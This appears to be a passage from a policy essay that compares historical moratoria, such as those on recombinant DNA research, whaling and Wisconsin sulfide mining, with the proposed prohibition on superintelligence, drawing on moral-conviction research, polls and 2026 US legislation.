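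The company that hoped to open a mine at Crandon, in northern Wisconsin, offered several distant mines as examples. Two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003 and ended the project before the department made a final ruling. Supporters of repeal later cited the state's Flambeau mine. According to LexBlog, that mine operated only from about 1993 to 1997, too briefly to pass the test for operating mines, and monitoring found elevated copper after it closed.

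Wisconsin Public Radio (2017) reported that regulators had never made a final determination that any applicant met the requirements, and that critics called the law a de facto ban. Governor Scott Walker signed the repeal in December 2017, after the State Assembly passed it by 53 votes to 38. He had voted for the moratorium as a member of the Assembly in 1998, when it passed there by 91 votes to 6.

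Walker justified the repeal by pointing to jobs and Wisconsin's mining heritage. Under the new test, described in InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*, the department must find that a mine's technology is *capable* of complying with environmental laws, which is much easier to show than a clean record. At the same time, legislators let mining companies give time-limited guarantees instead of maintaining a clean-up trust in perpetuity, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134*. A 2019 bill to restore the old conditions failed.

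### The five cases compared

| Case | What was halted | Lifting condition | Judge | Evidence that arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Better evaluation of the hazards, or methods of containing them | Scientists in the field | Containment methods, but little on the hazards | Mostly lifted after seven months, with precautions |
| Whaling, 1982 | All commercial catches | Scientific review by 1990, after which governments would consider new limits | Member governments, by a three-quarters vote | A procedure for setting safe catch limits | Still in force; Japan left in 2019 |
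| Radioactive dumping, 1983 | Dumping of all radioactive waste at sea | An expert report; from 1985, broader studies | Parties to the London Convention | No technical reason to single out sea dumping | Permanent ban in 1993 |
| Nuclear plants in California, 1976 | New fission plants | A demonstrated and federally approved means of waste disposal | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | None | Still in force; study due by 2028 |
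| Sulfide mining in Wisconsin, 1998 | New mining permits | Ten clean years at a working mine and ten at a closed one | State Department of Natural Resources | A few disputed examples | Repealed in 2017 |

None of the five moratoria was lifted because the people judging the evidence found that it met a demanding test. The Asilomar scientists came closest, but their test was easy. The two conditions that required the most evidence, in California and Wisconsin, were never met.

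### The judge's independence

The scientists at Asilomar judged their own condition in the DNA case, but they may not have let themselves off too quickly, because a more independent board later reached much the same conclusion. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of local residents with no stake in the research. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. The scientists' interest in the answer was a good reason to check it, but it does not show that they were wrong.

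The other cases offer little evidence about independent judges, because none had one whose decision was final. The whaling scientists could only advise. The state agencies in California and Wisconsin could make findings, but the legislature in each state could change the law at any time.

How easily people could bypass whoever judged the condition seems to have mattered more. Wisconsin's legislators could repeal the condition by an ordinary majority, without waiting for the department to apply it. Supporters of whaling needed three-quarters of the votes and could not get them, so Japan left the organisation. A rule that makes a moratorium hard for members to lift also makes leaving more attractive to those who want it lifted.

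### The cost of waiting

Who bore the burden of waiting explains more of the pattern. In 1974 the scientists who would decide when to resume were postponing their own experiments. Every month of delay held up their work, and they ended the halt at the first meeting called to discuss it.

By contrast, most governments gave up nothing by voting against whaling or dumping, since they did neither. Even the countries that had dumped waste could store it on land. When Britain was deciding whether to accept the permanent ban, The Independent pointed out that a regional agreement already prevented it from dumping for another 15 years. Refusing would have made Britain unpopular abroad with no immediate benefit. Japan and Norway did lose something under the whaling moratorium, and both found ways to hunt commercially despite it.

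California's moratorium on new nuclear plants was easy to maintain for decades because there was little demand to build them. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, formerly of the Natural Resources Defense Council, says that no utility or power producer in the state has had any interest in building such expensive plants. Pressure to end the moratorium has grown as the deadline for clean electricity approaches and, according to one opponent quoted in the same article, as AI companies look for power for their data centres.

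Cost alone does not explain when these moratoria end. Wisconsin's mining industry opposed the moratorium from the start, but repeal took nearly 20 years and a change in political control. In California, waiting has become more expensive, but the legislature has so far agreed only to a study.

### Whether the written objection was the real one

A condition can end a dispute only if supporters of the halt would accept the activity once the condition is met. This was mostly true of the DNA moratorium. The scientists who proposed it feared that dangerous molecules would spread, asked for ways to prevent that, and resumed work when they had them. Critics who objected to altering life at all had no part in writing the condition.

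Many governments and campaigners opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were, so a method for setting safe catch limits did not address their main objection. The same kind of mismatch seems to have occurred with the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. When the experts' report gave no reason to treat disposal at sea differently from other methods, the parties asked for different studies.

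Governments joined both halts for a mixture of reasons, and the scientific condition may have been the only wording that enough of them could accept, so it would be too simple to call this bad faith. California also had a legal reason for its wording, because a law that stated a safety objection would not have survived in court. The Supreme Court doubted that it could find a legislature's true motive, and anyone explaining these cases has the same problem. The opponents' real objection is often known only from what they did after the evidence came in, which is too late to help predict their response.

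A halt can continue after its written condition has been met, partly because that condition differs from its supporters' real objection. This difference matters less when a moratorium is repealed. Wisconsin's was repealed because its supporters lost power, and its opponents never had to show that they had answered anyone's objection.

### How far five cases can support a rule

Five cases cannot establish a general rule. They are well-known moratoria with contrasting endings, so they are not evidence of how common each ending is. Three possible explanations are also a lot for five cases, particularly when the person applying them already knows the outcomes. The judge's interest and the burden of waiting are especially hard to separate in the DNA case, because the same scientists were the judges and bore the burden.

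In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They announced a pause of 60 days, extended it, and ended it themselves after a year, much as the DNA scientists had ended theirs. The US government stopped funding similar research in 2014 and lifted its own halt in 2017, after adopting a new system of review. It had much less to gain from the experiments than the researchers did, so a moratorium can end even when the people who decide have no strong interest in resuming the work.

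The American moratoria on nuclear plants are a better comparison, because several states set nearly the same condition and the federal government failed to meet it in every case. Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017, while California's remains in force. All three states had the same evidence, so local politics and demand for electricity probably explain the different outcomes.

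The cases support at most a warning to drafters that a moratorium can end without its lifting condition being met. In these examples, meeting the condition mattered less than who could change the rule and what they lost by waiting.

### How AI differs

AI companies have far more at stake than the biologists of 1974 did. At that time no company sold products made with recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first firm built on the technique, did not exist until 1976. Frontier AI already brings in large revenues, and its developers have built expensive data centres in the expectation of more. If the burden of waiting matters as much as the five cases suggest, a moratorium on superintelligence would face strong pressure from the start to be lifted early or repealed. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training resembles the DNA moratorium in that the people whose work it delayed also decided when it could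 end.

AI also advances faster than the procedures in these cases did. The whaling scientists spent more than eight years on a formula for catch limits, and California has waited 50 years for a waste site. If a safety test for AI took eight years to design, developers would probably have long since replaced the systems it was meant for. A moratorium would give the test's designers time only if it actually stopped development.

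Leaving a superintelligence treaty would also do more damage than leaving the whaling commission. When Japan left the commission, it could hunt in its own waters, but it did not put whales everywhere at risk. A country that left a superintelligence treaty might build the system that the remaining members feared. A voting rule that makes a halt hard to lift has protected whales fairly well, but it could be riskier for AI if it drove out a leading developer's government.

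Mistakes with superintelligence might also be harder to correct. If the DNA scientists had resumed too early, they could have stopped again after the first warning, though an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall. Whaling nations can reduce their catches when a population declines. People might not be able to stop an unsafe superintelligence, so the low standard of evidence at Asilomar is a poor model for deciding when to end a halt on its development.

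One advantage of the superintelligence statement over the whaling decision is that it requires strong public support, which lets people refuse superintelligence openly, without having to pretend that the science is unfinished. The whaling decision made no allowance for objections that better science could not answer, so governments expressed them by rejecting or delaying the scientists' work.

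## Whether a condition weakens the moral claim

Many opponents of commercial whaling thought it was wrong regardless of how many whales there were, but the halt they won in 1982 came with a promise of scientific review. Campaigners in that position may worry that the condition undermines their objection, because if a favourable report could make whaling acceptable, perhaps it was never seriously wrong.

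### How a condition might weaken the claim

The worry can be set out as an argument in four steps.

1. Campaigners who say when a ban may end concede that the act would then be acceptable.
2. If so, the act is not wrong in itself. It has a fault, which engineers can try to fix.
3. Opponents of the ban no longer have to defend the act. They only need evidence that the fault has gone, or soon will.
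4. Stigma depends on a simple rule that people can apply without studying evidence, so none forms while experts argue.

*Stigma* here means a shared sense that doing something is disgraceful. It matters because it can restrain governments that have not signed a treaty.

The conditions in the superintelligence statement are a smaller concession than this argument implies, because meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition. They also do not make the whole matter a technical problem, since one of them is strong public support, which engineers cannot supply. But few people read a petition closely enough to notice these points.

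The argument that a condition weakens the moral claim applies better to autonomous weapons than to superintelligence. If campaigners had called for a halt only until machines could tell civilians from soldiers, a manufacturer with an impressive demonstration could have claimed to have met the condition. A campaigner who objects to machines killing people at all can reply that accuracy is irrelevant.

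### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, why simple limits on war can hold between enemies who can hardly talk to each other. Each side has to guess which limit the other will observe, so the limit has to stand out. He thought "no gas" had worked in the Second World War because it was "simple and unambiguous". "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Allowing gas only against soldiers, or only by defending forces, might have made sense, but neither side could have known that the other had settled on the same rule.

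Schelling said much the same about atomic weapons in the Korean War. A limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to keep than a rule against using them at all. He concluded that unspoken agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree.

All of Schelling's alternatives to "no gas" limit what the rule covers, however, whereas a lifting condition limits how long it lasts. Until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, "no superintelligence until scientists agree" means "no superintelligence". The rule becomes ambiguous when some governments think the condition has been met and others do not. A council that announced its verdict publicly could make it easy to recognise when a moratorium had ended. Schelling's reasoning therefore counts more against vague conditions with no judge, like the one in the superintelligence statement, than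 against conditions in general.

This argument is stronger against lifting a ban in stages. If governments gradually raised the limit on computing power, as Finke imagines, each new limit would be arbitrary, and a government that had accepted one increase would struggle to explain why it refused another. Schelling thought enemies may respect a limit partly because they might not find a new one in time if they broke it.

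Even without a condition, both campaigns would have trouble defining what they prohibit. "No weapons that target people" is a clear line, like "no gas", but "no weapons without meaningful human control" is closer to "some gas" because control comes in degrees. Superintelligence is even harder to define, since AI improves gradually and nothing marks the point at which a system significantly outperforms everyone on essentially all cognitive tasks.

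A treaty can define its terms and provide for inspections, so it relies less than an unspoken agreement does on having a conspicuous limit. But Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling says that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, does not itself explain why armies held back from using gas. Each side could retaliate if the other used it. Several governments had joined the protocol while reserving the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first. Gas still acquired a strong stigma, even though the legal commitment of these governments was conditional.

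### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, studied a similar stigma in her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*. She asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies such as North Vietnam that had none. Fear of the Soviet Union explains part of this restraint. Tannenwald argued that American leaders also came to regard using the weapons as wrong, and that this belief limited what they would seriously consider.

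The taboo covers nuclear weapons as a class, including small ones not much more powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some officials saw early on that this grouping mattered. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wanted to break down what he considered a false distinction between atomic and other weapons. This supports the claim that stigma needs a simple rule.

The nuclear taboo does not show that a rule has to be unconditional on paper. The United States has never accepted a general ban on using nuclear weapons, and its official policy still describes when it might use them. The taboo grew out of the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, public protest and decades in which nobody used the weapons again. Governments' conduct was simpler than their stated policies. Schelling later called this tradition "an asset to be treasured", in a passage that Athenarium quotes, but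 warned that it might not survive.

People also knew what gas and atomic bombs did to their victims before either weapon became stigmatized. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do, so a prohibition might at first create little stigma against building one, however its supporters worded it.

### When the condition describes the wrong

The opposing argument is that some moral prohibitions already include a condition. Doctors may not experiment on people without their consent. The same experiment may be acceptable once they consent, but nobody thinks this makes forced experiments a technical problem, because the lack of consent is what makes them wrong.

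Many signatories of the superintelligence statement object that companies are exposing everyone to a grave risk that people have not accepted. If that is the wrong, then the condition "not before it is safe and the public agrees" addresses it exactly. The same demand could even take a categorical form, as a rule never to expose humanity to such a danger without its consent and good evidence of safety.

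According to Zvi, Max Tegmark defended the superintelligence statement's lack of detail by comparing it to the demand to ban child labour. He argued that people were right to make that demand before they had defined "child" or "labour". The example also suggests that a condition need not weaken a moral claim, because laws against child labour stop protecting each child at a certain age, and this limit doesn't make them less moral.

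On this view, a permanent ban needs a reason that will always apply. Someone who wants superintelligence banned because it might kill everyone needs a further reason to keep the ban if it becomes safe and popular. Yampolskiy has one, since he thinks nobody can show that it is safe. A religious objector may have another. If an advocate gives no such reason, listeners may reasonably suspect exaggeration or a hidden objection, much as Philip Hammond suspected that governments had political reasons for rejecting his committee's work on whaling.

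A weakness of the comparison with medical experiments is that a doctor can check whether a patient has agreed, while public consent is much harder to establish and easier to manufacture. A condition requiring public consent can therefore describe the wrong exactly and still be easy to abuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, recalled hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop it.

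### Which grounds a condition suits

Anyone who thinks it degrading for a machine to sort people into targets would abandon that objection by asking for a ban only until the machines became accurate, though someone worried only about mistakes would concede nothing by asking for the same ban.

A condition weakens a principled objection to the act itself but suits an objection that depends on circumstances. This distinction does not settle every case, because a principle can contain a condition. No discovery about AI would refute the principle that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement, but whether a particular project breaks it depends on facts that can change. Much of the case against superintelligence has this form, so the people who make it can speak in moral terms and also say what would satisfy them.

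The condition is a worse fit for signatories with other reasons. Signatories who agree with Johnnie Moore that creating superintelligent machines is immoral have endorsed a text under which scientific agreement and public support might be enough to lift the prohibition. They could still try to persuade the public to refuse, but under the statement a refusal on moral grounds counts the same as one based on a fear of losing work.

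People can also support an outright ban because they distrust whoever would judge whether a condition had been met, but that distrust does not strengthen the moral case against the technology.

### Moral conviction and compromise

*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) examined whether people who see a political issue as a matter of right and wrong are less willing to compromise on it. Ryan asked participants how far their position reflected their "core moral beliefs and convictions". Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* reports that one of his studies had 1,610 participants and covered five issues, while another had 1,345 and covered only Social Security, the American state pension.

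An earlier version in Ryan's 2014 dissertation gives the size of the effects. He asked students and online workers about five issues, including same-sex marriage and collective bargaining, and described a possible compromise on each. He compared each person's answers across the issues and allowed for how extreme their opinion was and how important they found the issue. Approval of the compromise was about 0.15 lower among students and 0.12 lower among workers at the highest level of moral conviction than at the lowest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Extreme opinions had a somewhat larger effect. How much an issue affected people personally made no clear difference.

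In the Social Security study, participants also chose between two candidates who shared their view, one of whom was willing to negotiate on one point. Moral conviction reduced support for the negotiator by about 0.11 on a similar scale. Ryan then offered participants up to four dollars each, on condition that a group they disagreed with received money too. When the group was the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative organisation, 65 per cent refused any payment, compared with 44 per cent when it was a progressive organisation. People with stronger moral convictions were more likely to refuse, though the statistical evidence was weak.

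These results suggest that moral conviction makes supporters of a ban harder to buy off. It might also make them reject a two-tier treaty that gave them most of what they wanted. But Ryan measured convictions that people already had, so his results cannot show that adding a condition to a demand would weaken those convictions.

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* by varying the arguments that people read. They ran three experiments in the United States, one on crime-surveillance technology with 2,151 participants and two on hiring algorithms with 1,590 and 1,015. Some participants read moral arguments against the technology, about harm, unfairness or lost liberty. Others read that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

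Moral arguments and arguments about cost turned people against the technology by similar amounts. The moral arguments also made people more likely to see their opinion as a matter of right and wrong, while the arguments about cost made them slightly less likely to. In the last experiment, people who had read the moral arguments conceded less than the control group in a bargaining game played for money. The difference was small, about 0.16 standard deviations, and the other measures of compromise gave mixed results.

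The arguments about harm matter most here because they depend on how the technology performs, and a better algorithm might do less harm. Yet in the surveillance experiment, the message about harm strengthened moral conviction at least as much as the message about liberty. An objection to a risk can therefore feel like a moral objection. None of the messages said when the technology could return, so the experiment did not test whether the objection would still feel moral with such a condition attached.

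### The cost of abandoning a "never"

Campaigners may one day want to accept what they have opposed. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) studied how audiences judge leaders who change their minds after taking a moral or a practical stand. The scenarios concerned the death penalty and same-sex marriage, according to the University of Utah, where Kreps worked. Audiences saw moral stands as stronger commitments than practical ones, and were more likely to call leaders hypocrites for dropping them. Kreps said that leaders who take moral stands "look inspiring and persuasive at first" but look worse later if they change their minds.

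Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers combined their 15 studies in a meta-analysis because not every study found a significant effect on its own. One exception to the effect, according to Medical Xpress (2017), was that audiences did not think a leader less effective or less worthy of support if outside forces had compelled the change.

Kellogg Insight's *Surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* describes research by the psychologist Jacob Teeny, who found that the more certain people sound, the more surprising and hypocritical a later reversal seems to others. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he advises people who may change their minds to present themselves as open to rational argument.

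All this gives campaigners a reason to state a condition if they would accept the technology once it was met. They could then say that they had kept their word, whereas campaigners who had said "never" would have to explain why they had changed their minds. Kreps and colleagues compared moral stands with practical ones, so they did not test this. But Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, argues that such studies leave out details that people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. A condition that campaigners had published years earlier would be one such detail.

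The same findings offer some support for saying "never". If people suffer for breaking a moral commitment, others have more reason to trust them to keep it.

### Opposition to autonomous weapons under threat

A campaign's supporters may have conditional objections even when its demand is unconditional. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that most respondents, including most of the military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. She describes the results in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) and adds that people who were unsure tended to favour precaution.

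Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, started from Carpenter's survey and varied the circumstances respondents read about. Opposition fell when they learned that adversaries were already developing the weapons. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him telling an audience that people's moral qualms then "go away". He also found more support for using the weapons when the question concerned costs and benefits instead of morality, even among people who had read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

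Carpenter disputed whether his surveys measured the public's conscience. She has a point, because frightened people may support building a weapon they still think is wrong if they believe that facing an enemy who has it would be worse. But a stigma that disappears when an enemy starts building the weapon would be of little use to the campaign, which needs governments to hold back in exactly that situation. Even a treaty with no exceptions cannot by itself make its supporters' opposition unconditional.

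The result does not rule out a stronger stigma later. The nuclear taboo took many years to develop, and Horowitz asked about weapons that most of his respondents had probably never thought about.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compares a permanent ban with a conditional one. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same objection to the same technology, ending in either "never" or "not until it is safe". It would have to include both an objection to the act itself and an objection to its risks. If the analysis above is right, the condition should weaken moral conviction when people object to the act but not when they object to the risks. If it weakened conviction equally in both cases, campaigners worried about superintelligence would have a reason to drop the condition from their slogans, even though it describes their view accurately. A survey could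 not show whether a lasting stigma would form, because that takes years.

### Ball's reply and Kokotajlo's surprise

In an October 2025 argument on X that Zvi records, Dean Ball objected to the condition in the superintelligence statement, which he had called counterproductive and silly. The blogger Scott Alexander defended it as a statement of values that could come before any detailed policy. Ball accepted, up to a point, a comparison with the abolition of slavery, and wrote that he would have remained silent if the statement "had just said 'we shouldn't do this ever'". The phrase "until proven safe" bothered him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it.

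Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had imagined that the statement's drafters meant the condition to be conciliatory and make the statement more appealing to people like Ball. He concluded that "they were wrong" about that. Zvi agreed that most people would see the clause as conciliatory, but he doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban.

Ball's reaction fits the prediction that a condition moves the argument from values to evidence. People can take "never" as a declaration of belief, but once the demand includes a test, they ask who would run it and what research it would allow. However, "until proven safe" is Ball's own wording, and it sets a stricter condition than the statement does.

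His remark is also weak evidence that the condition weakened the moral claim. His complaint was the practical objection about circularity that he later put to Tegmark. He was guessing how he would have reacted to a different text, and his silence would not have meant that he agreed with it. He might have ignored a call for a permanent ban because he thought no government would adopt it. If a government had, the law would have needed definitions and enforcement, and he would probably have objected to those.

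The comparison with slavery shows how a condition can damage a moral cause. In the 1820s many British abolitionists wanted to free enslaved people gradually, after preparing them for freedom. Elizabeth Heyrick's 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* condemned this approach as helping the slaveholders. Requiring this preparation delayed the end of slavery while people went on suffering it. Under the superintelligence statement, however, the prohibition would begin at once, and the condition would delay its end.

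### A ban, a moratorium or "not for now"

Readers of the superintelligence statement have disagreed about what kind of demand it makes. Semafor called it a petition for a ban in its headline. Ball thought it would require a global ban, which, as Zvi understood him, would mean a worldwide organisation with almost unchecked power. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called it a "superintelligence moratorium". Zvi described it in his title as a call not to build superintelligence "For Now".

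Zvi insisted that the statement was not a call to pause AI. He pointed out that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they were right, any reasonable version of the prohibition would have little effect on AI development during that time. But Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology since fire had met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever".

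Some of these disagreements are about how long the prohibition would last. Halting superintelligence until it is proven safe can be seen as temporary or permanent, depending on how likely someone thinks the conditions are to be met. An explicitly permanent ban would have removed this ambiguity, but it would have lost signatories who want superintelligence eventually.

Krishnan equated a halt to superintelligence with a halt to AI in general, which raises a question of scope. A statement that said "never" could have been interpreted that way just as easily. The condition also does little to obscure the statement's current demand that nobody build superintelligence. If that rule fails to attract a stigma, a more likely reason is that people cannot tell which AI systems would break it.

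## Whether a condition wins more political support

Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that the condition in the superintelligence statement was there to win people over. It did not win over Dean Ball, but it could have attracted signatories who would not endorse a permanent ban, raised support among voters or made a law easier for legislators to accept.

### Signatories

The statement has unusually varied backers, including AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). Hardin also lists the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. More than 71,000 people have now signed.

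Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, is a small protest group with no comparable list. The Sanders and Casar bill has endorsements from several employees of AI companies. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Associated Press. But the bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so readers cannot tell from an endorsement which part the endorser cares about.

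At least one sympathetic organisation withheld full support. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He might have been objecting to the pause, the prison sentences, the new federal department or the permanence of the ban.

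Comparing FLI with Stop AI reveals little about the effect of wording, because FLI has money and famous supporters, while Stop AI blockades offices. FLI's own letters make a fairer comparison. Its 2015 letter asked for a ban on some autonomous weapons, with no condition for lifting it, and more than 30,000 people signed, including Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Its 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months in AI training and also drew over 30,000 signatures, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The superintelligence statement has more than twice as many, but it concerns a different subject and appeared when far more people were worried about AI.

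Individual signatories' statements are better evidence. Yoshua Bengio wants to advance safely towards superintelligence, and Stuart Russell denies that the statement is a ban in the usual sense. Neither would have found it easy to sign a permanent ban. Stephen Fry and Johnnie Moore, whose objections sound permanent, signed despite the condition. The condition therefore seems to have brought in people who hope for a safe superintelligence without driving away those who want none at all.

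### What Americans told pollsters

With its statement, FLI released a poll for which Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The pollsters described "superhuman AI", told people that critics warned of extreme risks while supporters promised enormous benefits, and had them rate reasons on both sides. They also asked how the development of superhuman AI should proceed.

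Thirty per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and another 34 per cent said developers should go ahead only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) A further 16 per cent held ambiguous views, and 16 per cent wanted development to continue, either through normal business processes or "as quickly as possible", which only 5 per cent chose.

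The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) states in its highlights that its headline figure of 64 per cent combines the answers "never" and "until it is proven safe and controllable". In the institute's less careful announcement, Hardin gave 64 per cent as the share who thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of those people had chosen "never". Max Tegmark claimed in the same announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone who did not answer "as quickly as possible", including the roughly 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes.

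A politician who proposed a conditional prohibition could hope for support from both the 30 per cent who never want superintelligence and the 34 per cent who want it only once it is proven safe, since both groups want a halt now. Only the 30 per cent could be counted on to support a permanent ban. Many of the other 34 per cent might still prefer a permanent ban to no law, but the pollsters did not ask them to choose between those two.

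A conditional halt was more popular for less advanced AI. For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human professionals, 40 per cent of respondents wanted a halt until it was proven safe, and only 17 per cent said "never".

In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar plan. Common Dreams, which did not name a client for the poll, reported support from 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans. Casar cited the poll in a radio interview (WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*), saying that about 70 per cent of Americans supported "an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence" and about 25 per cent opposed it. His numbers were roughly right, but the pollsters had asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban in a single question, so some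 respondents may have liked only the pause.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute favours regulation, so it also had a stake in the answers. It offered several of its policies in pairs, so readers can see how people respond to the same ban when the alternative changes.

| Pollster | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
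| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
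| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

A permanent ban can win about as much support in a poll as a temporary one if the question offers no milder option. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an earlier survey, linked to the same institute, in which 63 per cent wanted laws to stop superintelligence from ever being achieved. Support for the institute's temporary ban in 2026 was almost the same, although the questions differed and the surveys were years apart.

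The alternative made a much larger difference. Support for the temporary ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when it was safety standards. The institute found a smaller effect with data centres. Fifty-seven per cent wanted to ban new ones in their area if the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but only 38 per cent supported an identically worded ban if the alternative included safeguards. A condition therefore did not preserve support for a ban when people were offered a popular compromise. But the temporary ban was very broad, covering every system more powerful than today's. A conditional ban on superintelligence alone might have done better.

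Some of these opinions are not firm. In the poll for FLI, 39 per cent of the people who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was their second most popular approach. Similarly, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation. The 82 per cent who agreed that companies should first demonstrate control did not have to consider the drawbacks, or what should happen if another country went ahead.

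As far as the published reports show, none of these pollsters randomly assigned some people to a question that said "never" and others to the same question with "until it is safe" instead. Without that comparison, nobody can measure how many supporters the condition gains or loses.

### The new Congress

American politicians had been wary even of a temporary halt. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates were asked about Sanders's proposed pause, and almost all avoided a direct answer. That was in August, before he announced the permanent ban, so the ban's permanence cannot explain their hesitation.

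The midterm elections on 3 November improved the bill's prospects, but it is still unlikely to become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so even if the Democrats were united, they would need four Republican votes. If Donald Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

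Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for AI laws but warns that divided government makes the laws' scope and timing uncertain.

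The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called for the pause and the ban to top her party's agenda. She can point to an exit poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. But Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the anger to electricity bills, noise and pollution, so votes against data centres do not necessarily show opposition to superintelligence.

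Republicans have backed milder bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down. Both bills leave development legal unless the government acts. Moran also co-chairs a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties.

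Casar's idea for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is an attempt at a middle ground between these bills and his own. He raised it in an interview released on 11 November, days after posting "Ban RSI" on X. He thought Republicans might support it but named none in the remarks that Reason quotes. Its loose condition might make it easier for them to accept, but it would also drop the new department, the wider pause and the general ban on superintelligence. If Republicans did support it, it would be unclear whether the condition or the narrower scope had persuaded them.

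An early sign is discouraging. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which is much less than a ban, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. He may have reasons unrelated to those requirements, since the new version would also let states pass stricter AI laws than the federal one, and many Republicans oppose that.

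### 163 states and no treaty on weapons

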